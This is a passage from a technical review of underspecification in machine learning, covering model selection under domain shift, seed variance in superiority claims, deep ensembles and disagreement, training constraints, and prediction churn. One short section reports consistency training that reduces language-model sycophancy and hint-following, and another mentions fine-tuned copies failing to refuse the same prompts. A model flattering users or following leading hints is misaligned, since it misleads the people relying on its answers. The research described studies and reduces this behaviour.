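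The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains for four of the methods. The last three each add a constraint that discourages the model from treating the training domains differently.

| Method | Training-domain selection | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
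| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

IRM ranks eighth of the nine methods under training-domain selection and second under the oracle. The improvement comes from a dataset of coloured digits in which colour is a misleading clue. IRM scored 51.8% on it with training-domain selection and 70.2% with the oracle, so the 20 settings included far better models that training-domain selection did not pick. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting its models, and that researchers should label oracle results as such. Under each rule, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

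Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that DomainBed still leaks information about the hidden domain. Its networks are pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, which resemble some of the hidden domains. On pictures of office objects, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and fine-tuning the whole network gave 65.5%, which suggests that much of the performance came from pretraining. Researchers can also use the hidden domain when choosing which hyperparameter ranges to search.

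Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all. They also recommend testing each model on several hidden domains, because it is harder to tune one model to all of them. In one comparison, going from one hidden domain to three cut the oracle's advantage from 1.26 points to 0.72. When they compared ten methods under revised rules, RSC rose from seventh place to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth or sixth, depending on the network. SWAD came first every time.

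*Moment Alignment* (2025) makes nearly the opposite objection, that selecting on the target domain is more realistic because few practitioners would deploy a model without trying it on some target data. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher who claims that a method works on unseen domains must keep the target hidden, while an engineer building for a known clinic should label some of its photographs and use them to choose a model. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) argues that validation data from another distribution can't in general be used to select a model reliably, and it develops a way to choose which examples to label.

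### A better model or a better method

With enough test data, a hospital choosing between two finished models can learn how each will perform on its patients. A claim that one training method beats another is about all the models the two methods could produce, so more test data can't settle it if there is only one model from each. *The FID Lottery* (2026) gives an example from image generators. With one architecture, the luckiest seed took one million training steps to reach the image quality that the unluckiest reached in two million. A team could reasonably use the lucky generator, but researchers comparing a new method with an old one, using one run of each, might mistake a difference like this for a doubling of training speed.

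Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated how often such claims could be wrong because of small test sets. They examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference, over 80% of which included a claim to outperform earlier methods. The median improvement was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation (outlining a structure such as a tumour). In 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, they estimated a greater than 5% chance that the top two methods were ranked in the wrong order.

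*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, by Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, adds the variation between seeds. For segmentation, the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_As_B}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the SDs of each method's scores across images, $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores, $n$ is the number of test images, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the SDs between seeds. Only the first term shrinks as the test set grows. The probability of a false claim is the chance that a $t$-distributed variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom exceeds the observed improvement divided by SE.

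Sanchez and colleagues set both $\delta$ values to 0.01, a typical figure from earlier studies of repeated training. With their other values ($s = 0.197$ and $r = 0.67$), the formula gives the smallest improvement that keeps the probability of a false claim at 5%:

| Test images | Ignoring seeds | Including seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
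| Unlimited | 0 | 0.023 |

Their simulations lead to the same conclusion. A claimed improvement of about 0.01 is likely to be false whatever the size of the test set, and an improvement has to be larger than about 0.03 to be convincing. For classification with fewer than 300 test images, even a difference of 6 points isn't enough.

The size of the effect depends heavily on $\delta$, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 in the studies Sanchez and colleagues used. Those studies had between 16 and 188 test images, and they expect less variation on larger test sets. One reason, based on Jordan's results, is that much of the measured spread between runs can be test-set noise, which the first term already partly covers. Sanchez and colleagues' figure of 0.03 may therefore be too strict for large test sets. Researchers can also lower the requirement by training more models. With ten runs of each method,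 the variance of each average due to seeds falls to a tenth, and the requirement for an unlimited test set falls from 0.023 to 0.007.

### When no candidate is good enough

A team can only select a model that its pipeline has produced. If one seed in 20 gives the mole classifier the border rule, training 20 candidates gives a 64% chance of producing at least one such model, and reaching a 95% chance takes 59 candidates. If no seed gives the border rule, training more candidates won't help. None of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT could reliably tell subject from object, so a team that needed this ability would have had to change the training.

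The stress test also has to resemble deployment. In the example with 20 candidates, the winner's true accuracy on the stress test was 1.3 points above average. If true accuracy varies as much between candidates in deployment as on the test, but the two accuracies have a correlation of only 0.3, the winner's expected lead in deployment is 0.4 points. Most pairs of image collections in Jordan's study had correlations below 0.1, which would reduce the lead to less than 0.13 points.

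## Combining models and using their disagreement

An engineer who has trained several good models can deploy them together as an ensemble instead of picking one. Averaging their predictions may improve accuracy. She can also treat disagreement between the models on an input as a warning and send that input to a person.

### Deep ensembles

The members of a deep ensemble are copies of one neural network trained from different seeds. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this as a simple way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Every member trains on all the data, with its own initial weights and data order, and they recommend five members by default. For an input $x$, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' predicted probabilities:

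$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x).$$

Many older ensembles gave each member a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data.

Combining networks trained from different seeds helps only if the seeds lead to different solutions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks from separate runs with networks saved at different points of one run. Networks from the same run made similar predictions, while those from separate runs had similar accuracy but made different predictions, even when a path of low loss connected their weights. The paper also tested networks trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers. The average divergence between predictions,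 which is zero if they are identical, was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 within a run. Saving several checkpoints of one run takes less computation than training several networks, but it gives a much less varied ensemble.

### Shared doubt and disagreement

Suppose three copies of the mole classifier estimate the probability of melanoma. With two classes, a simple measure of uncertainty is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for an even chance. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use a general form of this measure and split the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

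$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} 2p_m(1-p_m) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}_m(p_m).$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual members, and the second comes from their disagreement.

| Photograph | Three predictions | Average | Total uncertainty | Members' own | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar, clear | 0.90, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.002 |
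| Familiar, borderline | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.003 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.95, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.170 | 0.310 |

The last two photographs have the same average prediction, so the average can't distinguish them. Every model's prediction for the borderline mole is uncertain, but two models predict opposite diagnoses for the unfamiliar one with near certainty. This disagreement suggests that the training data don't determine the answer.

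*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same split using entropy, another measure of uncertainty, and does not claim that disagreement is a calibrated probability of error. The 0.310 in the table is useful for ranking photographs, but it doesn't mean a 31% chance of a wrong diagnosis.

### Averaging for accuracy

Disagreement also determines how much averaging helps. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, summed over the classes, so lower is better. If the unfamiliar mole is a melanoma, the three models score 0.005, 0.08 and 1.805, an average of 0.63. The averaged prediction scores 0.32. The improvement of 0.31 equals the disagreement in the table, as it would for any input and any right answer. By this measure, the ensemble is always at least as good as its average member, but it can be much worse than its best member, which scored 0.005 here.

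Averaging should help more on unfamiliar data, because models usually disagree more there. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found this in simulated forecasts of El Niño, where an ensemble's advantage over a single model grew as climate change moved conditions away from the training data.

Abe and colleagues asked whether one larger network could do as well as an ensemble. They trained five copies of each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and of each of three designs on ImageNet, and averaged the predictions of four copies at a time. The ensembles were more accurate than their members under shift, but only by as much as the accuracy line for single models predicted from their higher held-out accuracy. For example, if averaging raises held-out accuracy from 95% to 96%, Baek and colleagues' line for foggy CIFAR-10 images predicts that accuracy in fog will rise from 87.4% to about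 89.1%. Ensembles that mixed different designs did no better.

In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on held-out images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on held-out data and 0.76 under distribution shift. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, because training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

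### The average against the best member

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues use an experiment to support their objection that averaging mixes good models with bad ones. They averaged groups of different sizes from their 50 ResNet-50 models and compared each average with the best single model. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, averaging improved accuracy substantially. The more the models varied on a stress test, the larger the group had to be to beat the best single model. On pixelated images, even the average of all 50 did not beat it.

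The paper doesn't mention using separate images to choose the best model, so that model's score may be partly luck. This hardly matters for pixelated images, because the models' scores differ by far more than test-set noise can explain. The best of 50 such models would typically lead the average member by 5.4 points, with only about 0.03 points due to luck. On ObjectNet, where the models' scores differed much less, luck could account for much more of the lead.

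A more serious limitation is that finding the best model requires labelled pixelated images, while averaging requires none. The best model for pixelated images may also be ordinary on blurred ones. The experiment supports selecting a single model when the engineer knows which condition matters and can test for it. Otherwise, averaging at least protects her from an unlucky seed. She can also combine the two approaches, as D'Amour and colleagues suggest, by averaging only the models that meet her requirements.

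### Disagreement as a warning

To use disagreement as a warning, the engineer ranks new inputs by how much the models disagree on them and sends the highest-ranked ones to a person. Agreement over a whole dataset can help estimate average accuracy, but she needs to know which individual predictions to distrust.

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested an ensemble of three networks that outline brain tumours, using 271 cases with artificially degraded scans. Disagreement among the networks rose by about 23% under severe brightness distortion and 31% under severe blur, while the confidence of a single network barely changed. Disagreement was therefore a better sign that something was wrong with a scan, but it became less useful for finding errors in the outline as the damage became more severe.

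*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied an ensemble of models that predict how a scene with a movable block will change. For predictions one step ahead in familiar situations, the models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the error and identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUC of 0.80. When the models predicted further ahead from their own predictions, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Across all steps, the step number ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

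How an ensemble is built also matters. Many medical teams use the models left over from cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared five such models with one model trained with five different seeds, on three collections of medical images. The seed ensembles were equally accurate, better calibrated and better at detecting failures, so the paper recommends them for deciding which cases to refer to a person. Cross-validation ensembles were sometimes better at showing where human experts disagreed.

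Abe and colleagues question whether disagreement between models provides much information beyond a single model's uncertainty. The members of their ensembles disagreed more on shifted images than on held-out ones. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same in both sets. Under these shifts, the members' uncertainty was enough to predict how much they would disagree.

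This may not hold when the models have learned different rules. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), networks trained on digits whose colour perfectly predicted the label were fully confident but disagreed on nearly all test images, so a single network's confidence would not have revealed the problem.

### The cost

An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single model, and about five times as much storage. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that training the models in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce total computation or storage.

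Pretraining several large language models often takes too much compute to be practical. Five of the seven-billion-parameter pretraining runs that Chang and colleagues cite would take about 75,000 GPU-hours in total. Fine-tuning one pretrained model five times takes far less compute, but the copies may be too alike. In Chang and colleagues' work, copies fine-tuned from the same pretraining run failed to refuse nearly the same set of prompts, so disagreement between them would give little warning of such a failure.

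Other methods fit several ensemble members into one network. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists batch, masked and packed ensembles as methods aiming for comparable uncertainty estimates with fewer resources. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested batch ensembles on three tabular datasets under shift. They were more accurate than a deep ensemble on one dataset and tied with it on the other two. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about networks with billions of parameters.

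### When every member is wrong

Networks trained from different random seeds often misclassify the same images. Fort and colleagues calculate how often two networks would disagree if their errors were independent. Two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks, which were about that accurate, disagreed on only 10.7%. At 90% accuracy, that rate implies that both networks are wrong on at least 4.6% of images, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

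The problem is worse when the models share a shortcut. In the mole example, the ruler rule is wrong on the 40% of photographs where it conflicts with the border rule. The next table shows the results of combining five equally confident models.

| Seeds that produce the border rule | Average follows the border rule | Members conflict | All follow the ruler rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99% | 41% | under 0.01% |
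| 50% | 50% | 94% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 41% | 59% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If only 10% of seeds produce the border rule, averaging almost never gives the right diagnosis on the photographs where the border and ruler rules conflict. Disagreement is more useful, because one dissenting member is enough to flag all of these photographs. Such a member is present in 41% of five-member ensembles and 88% of 20-member ensembles. In the rest, every member follows the ruler rule, so there is no warning.

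An engineer with labelled data from the new clinic can measure this directly. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines "average wrong agreement" as the share of comparisons between two members in which both give the same wrong answer. For an ensemble that has learned only the ruler rule, this share would be 40%.

### Training members to disagree

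If ordinary seeds all produce the ruler rule, the engineer can train the members to differ. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method called DivDis for this. It requires labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new setting. The members are separate output layers, called heads, on one shared network. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

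The first term is each head's loss on the labelled data, so every head has to do well there. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero if one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so a head can't give every new input the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how much the last two terms count.

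In the mole example, the mutual information between two heads is 0.69 if both follow the border rule and 0.02 if one follows the border rule and the other the ruler rule. The heads could also disagree on the same 40% of photographs if one required both clues for melanoma and the other accepted either, but their mutual information would be 0.13. The objective therefore favours giving each rule its own head.

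The engineer then has to choose a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the few at the top, and the head that gets the most right is kept. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of the Waterbirds photographs in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird in training. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, accuracy was 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble and 82.4% for DivDis. Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so neither member had learned to rely on the bird. On tissue slides from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, while five other methods that used unlabelled data scored between 67.7% and 86.7%. On CelebA, when they tuned each method for the worst-performing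 group, DivDis reached 55.0% on that group and the best rival reached 81.1%.

Results depend heavily on the choice of unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled input. DivDis worked best when the misleading clue predicted the correct label for half of the unlabelled inputs, and D-BAT worked best when it never did. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two models did not meaningfully improve it. These results assume that someone always picks the best of the trained models, so a team with few labels could do worse.

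More recent work tries to create suitable data or avoid the need for it. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images, then trains the heads to label the clear ones correctly and disagree on the blurred ones. This could make disagreement a better warning of unfamiliar images, but blurring a mole and its ruler together wouldn't separate a rule based on the mole from one based on the ruler. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that one method overcame the preference for simple features on a small artificial task but was ineffective on harder ones. Searching for diversity only on difficult examples either produced the same solutions as ordinary seeds or led to other misleading clues.

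## Adding constraints to training

Picking one good model, or averaging several, only works with the models that a pipeline happens to return. An engineer can also change the training so that it returns models with the behaviour she needs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* gives a reason to expect that this need not lower held-out accuracy. If many models fit the data equally well, an added requirement can select among them.

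### From a requirement to a penalty

Let $g(f)$ measure how badly a model $f$ breaks the requirement, and let $\kappa$ be the largest violation the engineer will accept. Training then becomes

$$\min_f\ \mathrm{loss}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(f)\le\kappa.$$

If any model with near-optimal risk stays within the limit, the best permitted model has near-optimal risk too, since it is at least as good as that one. If there is no such model, held-out performance has to fall. Many engineers replace the limit with a penalty of adjustable strength $\lambda$:

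$$\min_f\ \mathrm{loss}(f)+\lambda\,g(f).$$

The mole classifier shows how a penalty picks one solution from a set of equal ones. Every training photograph shows either both an irregular border ($x_1$) and a ruler ($x_2$) or neither, so the average squared error is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2$. It is zero everywhere on the line $w_1+w_2=1$. A requirement to ignore the ruler adds a penalty on $w_2$:

$$\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2+\lambda w_2^2.$$

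Both terms are zero only at $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$, which is the border rule. Training with any positive $\lambda$ leads to this solution from every seed, and held-out accuracy stays at 100%. With a very small $\lambda$, though, $w_2$ shrinks slowly, so a run that stops early can still return the ruler rule.

A penalty on $w_1$ would be just as easy to add, and training would then select the ruler rule every time. The engineer has to know which requirement is right, because she can't determine this from the held-out test.

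Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often a poor way to enforce a requirement that must be met. In convex problems like this one, a suitable $\lambda$ gives the penalized and constrained problems the same solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and there may be no such $\lambda$. For example, the smallest value of $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\kappa$, is at $x=\arcsin\kappa$. But $\cos x+\lambda\sin x$ always has its minimum at one end of the range, so no $\lambda$ gives the right answer. Ramirez et al. recommend adjusting $\lambda$ during training instead, raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it while the model is below the limit. In two timing tests, this increased training time by about 5% and 2%.

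### Removing a feature

The simplest constraint is to delete an input that the model shouldn't use. D'Amour and colleagues retrained their kidney-injury model without the timestamps, because changing the recorded hour had altered its predictions. The new model scored 36.8 out of 100 on the held-out test, compared with 34.6 to 36.6 for the 15 models with timestamps, so deleting them didn't visibly reduce performance. They call this result, which comes from a single model, preliminary.

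A small classifier attached to the retrained model could still identify the time of day, divided into four six-hour windows, with 85% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The pattern of blood tests is a likely source of this information. Staff measured creatinine in 3.6% of the six-hour steps between midnight and 6 a.m., but in only 0.7% of those after 6 p.m. Deleting a feature doesn't remove its information if the remaining features reveal it, so although changing the recorded hour can no longer affect this model, changing the list of tests might.

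### Matched pairs

A ruler is part of the photograph, not a separate column of data that the engineer can delete. The engineer can instead photograph each mole with and without a ruler, without needing a diagnosis, and penalize the squared difference between the two scores. For a mole with an irregular border, the scores are $w_1+w_2$ and $w_1$, so the penalty is $w_2^2$, as before.

Language model developers use the same idea to reduce sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash became less sycophantic after being trained to respond to a prompt containing a leading hint as it would without the hint.

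Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four versions of consistency training to two small models, using multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made the models follow wrong hints less. But on questions that a model got wrong without a hint, a hint naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as a hint naming another wrong one. Every hint in training came before the question, and when the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods reduced hint-following by less than a tenth.

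The model loses the benefit of helpful hints because it is required to give the same answer with and without the hint, and ignoring every hint satisfies that requirement perfectly. The requirement suits rulers, which never change the diagnosis, but hints are sometimes correct. The dependence on position is a separate failure that occurs because the pairs didn't cover all the places where a hint can appear.

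### Penalties on explanations

An engineer who can't make matched pairs can mark the parts of each input that should be irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalize the model's sensitivity to those parts. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if someone has marked part $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$. The penalty is

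$$\lambda\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_k(x_n)\Big)^2.$$

The derivative measures how much a small change to that part of the input would change the prediction. In the linear mole classifier, the score's derivative with respect to the ruler is $w_2$, so penalizing its square gives the penalty $\lambda w_2^2$ again.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test. A network trained with the penalty, with the patches marked as irrelevant, scored 96%, the same as an ordinary network of that design reached on digits without patches.

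Another of their experiments shows a problem with using retraining as a diagnosis: a failure shared by every seed may still not be structural. They made small coloured images that a model could classify by either the corner pixels or the top row. The network learned the corner rule on every random restart. When they penalized reliance on the corners, it learned the top-row rule, which also gives high accuracy. New seeds had not revealed that the optimizer was consistently selecting one of two adequate rules, but the constraint did.

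Someone has to mark the inputs, which took about 1,000 examples in this experiment, or 50 when every training batch included some of them. Marking is harder when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean little to a person. The penalty covers only small changes, so a model could have a low penalty and still change its prediction when the whole ruler is removed. Validation accuracy can't be used to choose $\lambda$, because the validation images contain the same misleading patch. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss.

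### Fixing a parameter with outside data

D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemic forecasters use data on the course of infection in patients to fix the infectious period $D$. An error in that measurement can change the forecast without showing up in a held-out test on early case counts. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, using $D=8$ days instead of 10 lowers the forecast peak from 30% of the population to 25%.

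### Prostate cancer

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* is the most direct study of constraints as a remedy for underspecification. It predicts whether patients would be alive ten years after surgery or radiation for prostate cancer, using 23 features of 85,432 patients in a US cancer registry. The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. After a further discussion with one clinician, they settled on nine features for which an increase should only lower the predicted survival. These included age, tumour stage, the level of a blood protein called PSA, and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

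They used XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees. To check a feature, they set it to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predicted survival, and repeated this for each possible value. An ordinary model trained on 68,345 patients violated the clinicians' expectations for tumour stage, PSA and one of the cell grades, with predicted survival rising in places where it should have fallen. Some of these violations occurred at values with plenty of training data.

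The investigators then turned on XGBoost's monotonic constraints for the nine features. With this setting, the program accepts only splits and leaf values that keep the prediction moving in the required direction. The violations disappeared, and the AUC stayed at 0.77.

They also trained both kinds of model on random samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, 300 times at each size. The constrained models performed better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two performed about the same with larger samples. They still made different predictions for individual patients at every size. When the investigators reversed the constraints, so that a more advanced tumour could only raise predicted survival, performance was worse at every size. The registry data were therefore informative enough for constraints in the wrong direction to hurt performance, even though they hadn't prevented local violations of the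 correct direction.

This is good evidence that the requirement lowered the AUC little, if at all, though two AUCs that both round to 0.77 can differ by almost 0.01. All the test patients came from the same registry as the training patients, so the study doesn't show that the constrained model would do better at a new hospital.

Clinicians also didn't clearly prefer the constrained model. Six of them compared charts of the features that mattered most to each model's prediction, for 216 patients in total, and chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41% to 54%). They were more likely to choose it when the two charts differed more. Reviewing single predictions would have been a poor substitute for asking clinicians directly what the model should do.

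### Whether constraints cost accuracy

In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) used three programs to train models with and without monotonic constraints on five public datasets about loans and bankruptcy. He then calculated the percentage of AUC lost by adding the constraints. The last column shows the loss when he reversed the constraints, which he tried only with XGBoost.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features constrained | AUC lost | AUC lost, reversed |
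| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 4% |

The constraints barely reduced AUC on the two largest datasets. The Lending Club test is the most realistic, since Koklev trained on loans up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. The constraints didn't improve accuracy on the later loans either. Across all the datasets, 10 of the 15 comparisons showed a detectable loss of AUC, so "no cost" isn't literally true. His intervals cover only the choice of test examples, so variation between training runs could explain some of the smaller losses. The prostate study reported rounded AUCs, which would have hidden a loss of 1%.

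The Polish data are the clearest evidence that constraints can reduce performance. AUC fell, and the Brier score worsened by 13%. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints left too little flexibility for a dataset of this size. But reversing the constraints reduced performance only about 1.6 times as much as imposing them in the assumed directions, compared with 68 times on Lending Club. If most of the assumed directions had been right and important, reversing them should have done much more damage, so some of them may be wrong for these companies.

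A structural problem is another reason a constraint can lower held-out accuracy. Suppose every melanoma in the training photographs has a ruler beside it, but one in ten has a regular border. The ruler rule still scores 100% on held-out photographs, while the border rule scores 95%, so forbidding the ruler rule lowers held-out accuracy by 5 points. The engineer should accept that loss if rulers at the new clinic have nothing to do with the diagnosis, because the ruler rule would be right only half the time there.

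The method used to impose a requirement can also reduce accuracy by more than the requirement makes necessary. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Of the 20 fixed penalties they tried, the one that came closest to the limit overshot it and gave 74% accuracy. Adjusting the penalty during training met the limit almost exactly and gave 84% accuracy.

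A drop in held-out accuracy after adding constraints can help diagnose a problem, but it has several possible causes. The engineer can first rule out a poorly tuned penalty by adjusting its strength. She can then remove the constraints one at a time to find the one responsible, and ask an expert whether it is true. If it is, the unconstrained model was probably relying on something that predicts the answer in the training data but shouldn't matter in deployment. Labelled examples from deployment can confirm this, because the constrained model should do better on them.

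If accuracy doesn't fall, the constraint has determined a behaviour that the training data left undetermined. This doesn't prove that the requirement was right, as the penalty on $w_1$ shows.

To measure a small drop in held-out accuracy, a developer needs several runs with the constraint and several without. Sellam and colleagues recommend pairing the runs when both versions can start from the same pretrained model, so that the comparison can account for what they share. Even without pairing, ten runs of each version can detect a drop of about 0.13 points if held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, as it does for the ResNet-50 models.

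### Testing again after adding a constraint

A constraint controls only the behaviour it describes. Suppose a colour tint ($x_3$) from one camera also appears in every melanoma photograph and in no others. With the penalty on the ruler, training ends at $w_2=0$ and $w_1+w_3=1$, but the difference $w_1-w_3$ stays at its starting value. The seed therefore still determines how the model splits its weight between the border and the tint, although it no longer affects whether the model uses the ruler.

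A constraint can also make other behaviour worse. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, studied training that minimizes the error of the worst-performing group among those the engineer has listed. They prove that there is always at least one group for which, if the engineer leaves it off the list, either ordinary training would have met the incomplete objective equally well, or some model that is optimal for that objective does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training. The theorem doesn't establish how often harm occurs. In one of their comparisons, on a registry of heart patients, IRM without group labels averaged 89.9% accuracy on its worst group over three runs, while ordinary training averaged 93.3%.

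The engineer should therefore train several models with the constraint, each from a new seed, and repeat all her stress tests on them using held-out examples. These should include the ruler test, because a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. If the models now behave alike on the ruler test but still differ on photographs from a new camera, the pipeline is still underspecified in that respect, and she needs another constraint or a way to choose between the models.

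## Replacing a deployed model without needless changes in its predictions

A model that passes every stress test usually still has to replace one that people already use. The new model may be more accurate on average but give many users different answers. Prediction churn is the disagreement between a deployed model and its retrained replacement.

### Why changed predictions are costly

Teams retrain models because they have more data, new features or a better algorithm. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "churn" for differences between the old and new models' predictions, and gave two reasons to avoid unnecessary changes. First, they disorient users and disrupt other software that relies on the model's outputs. For example, a hospital may have set its alarm threshold to suit the old model's risk estimates. Second, they make it harder to tell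 whether the new model is better.

Users also learn which cases a model handles well. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) point out that a new error on one of those cases reduces trust, even if overall accuracy has risen. In lending, the new model may refuse a loan to an applicant whom the old one would have approved.

For a deployed model $f$ and its replacement $g$, churn is

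$$C(f,g) = \Pr_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)\ne g(x)\big].$$

Measuring it requires no labels. When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates, a bound that Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, use. It also can't be smaller than the difference between their error rates:

$$|\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}(g)| \le C(f,g) \le \mathrm{err}(f)+\mathrm{err}(g).$$

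Cormier and colleagues give the example of replacing a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. Churn, the percentage of predictions that change, can then be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

| | Best case | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old errors corrected (wins) | 1% | 10% |
| New errors (losses) | 0% | 9% |
| Churn | 1% | 19% |

A team wants the changes that correct errors, or wins. With two classes, churn equals the gain in accuracy plus twice the losses, or new errors, because each loss cancels one win. Cormier and colleagues call these cancelling wins and losses unnecessary churn, which makes up 18 of the 19 points in the worst case. With more classes, a model can also replace one wrong answer with another. Adam and colleagues call this a benign flip and focus on the losses, or negative flips.

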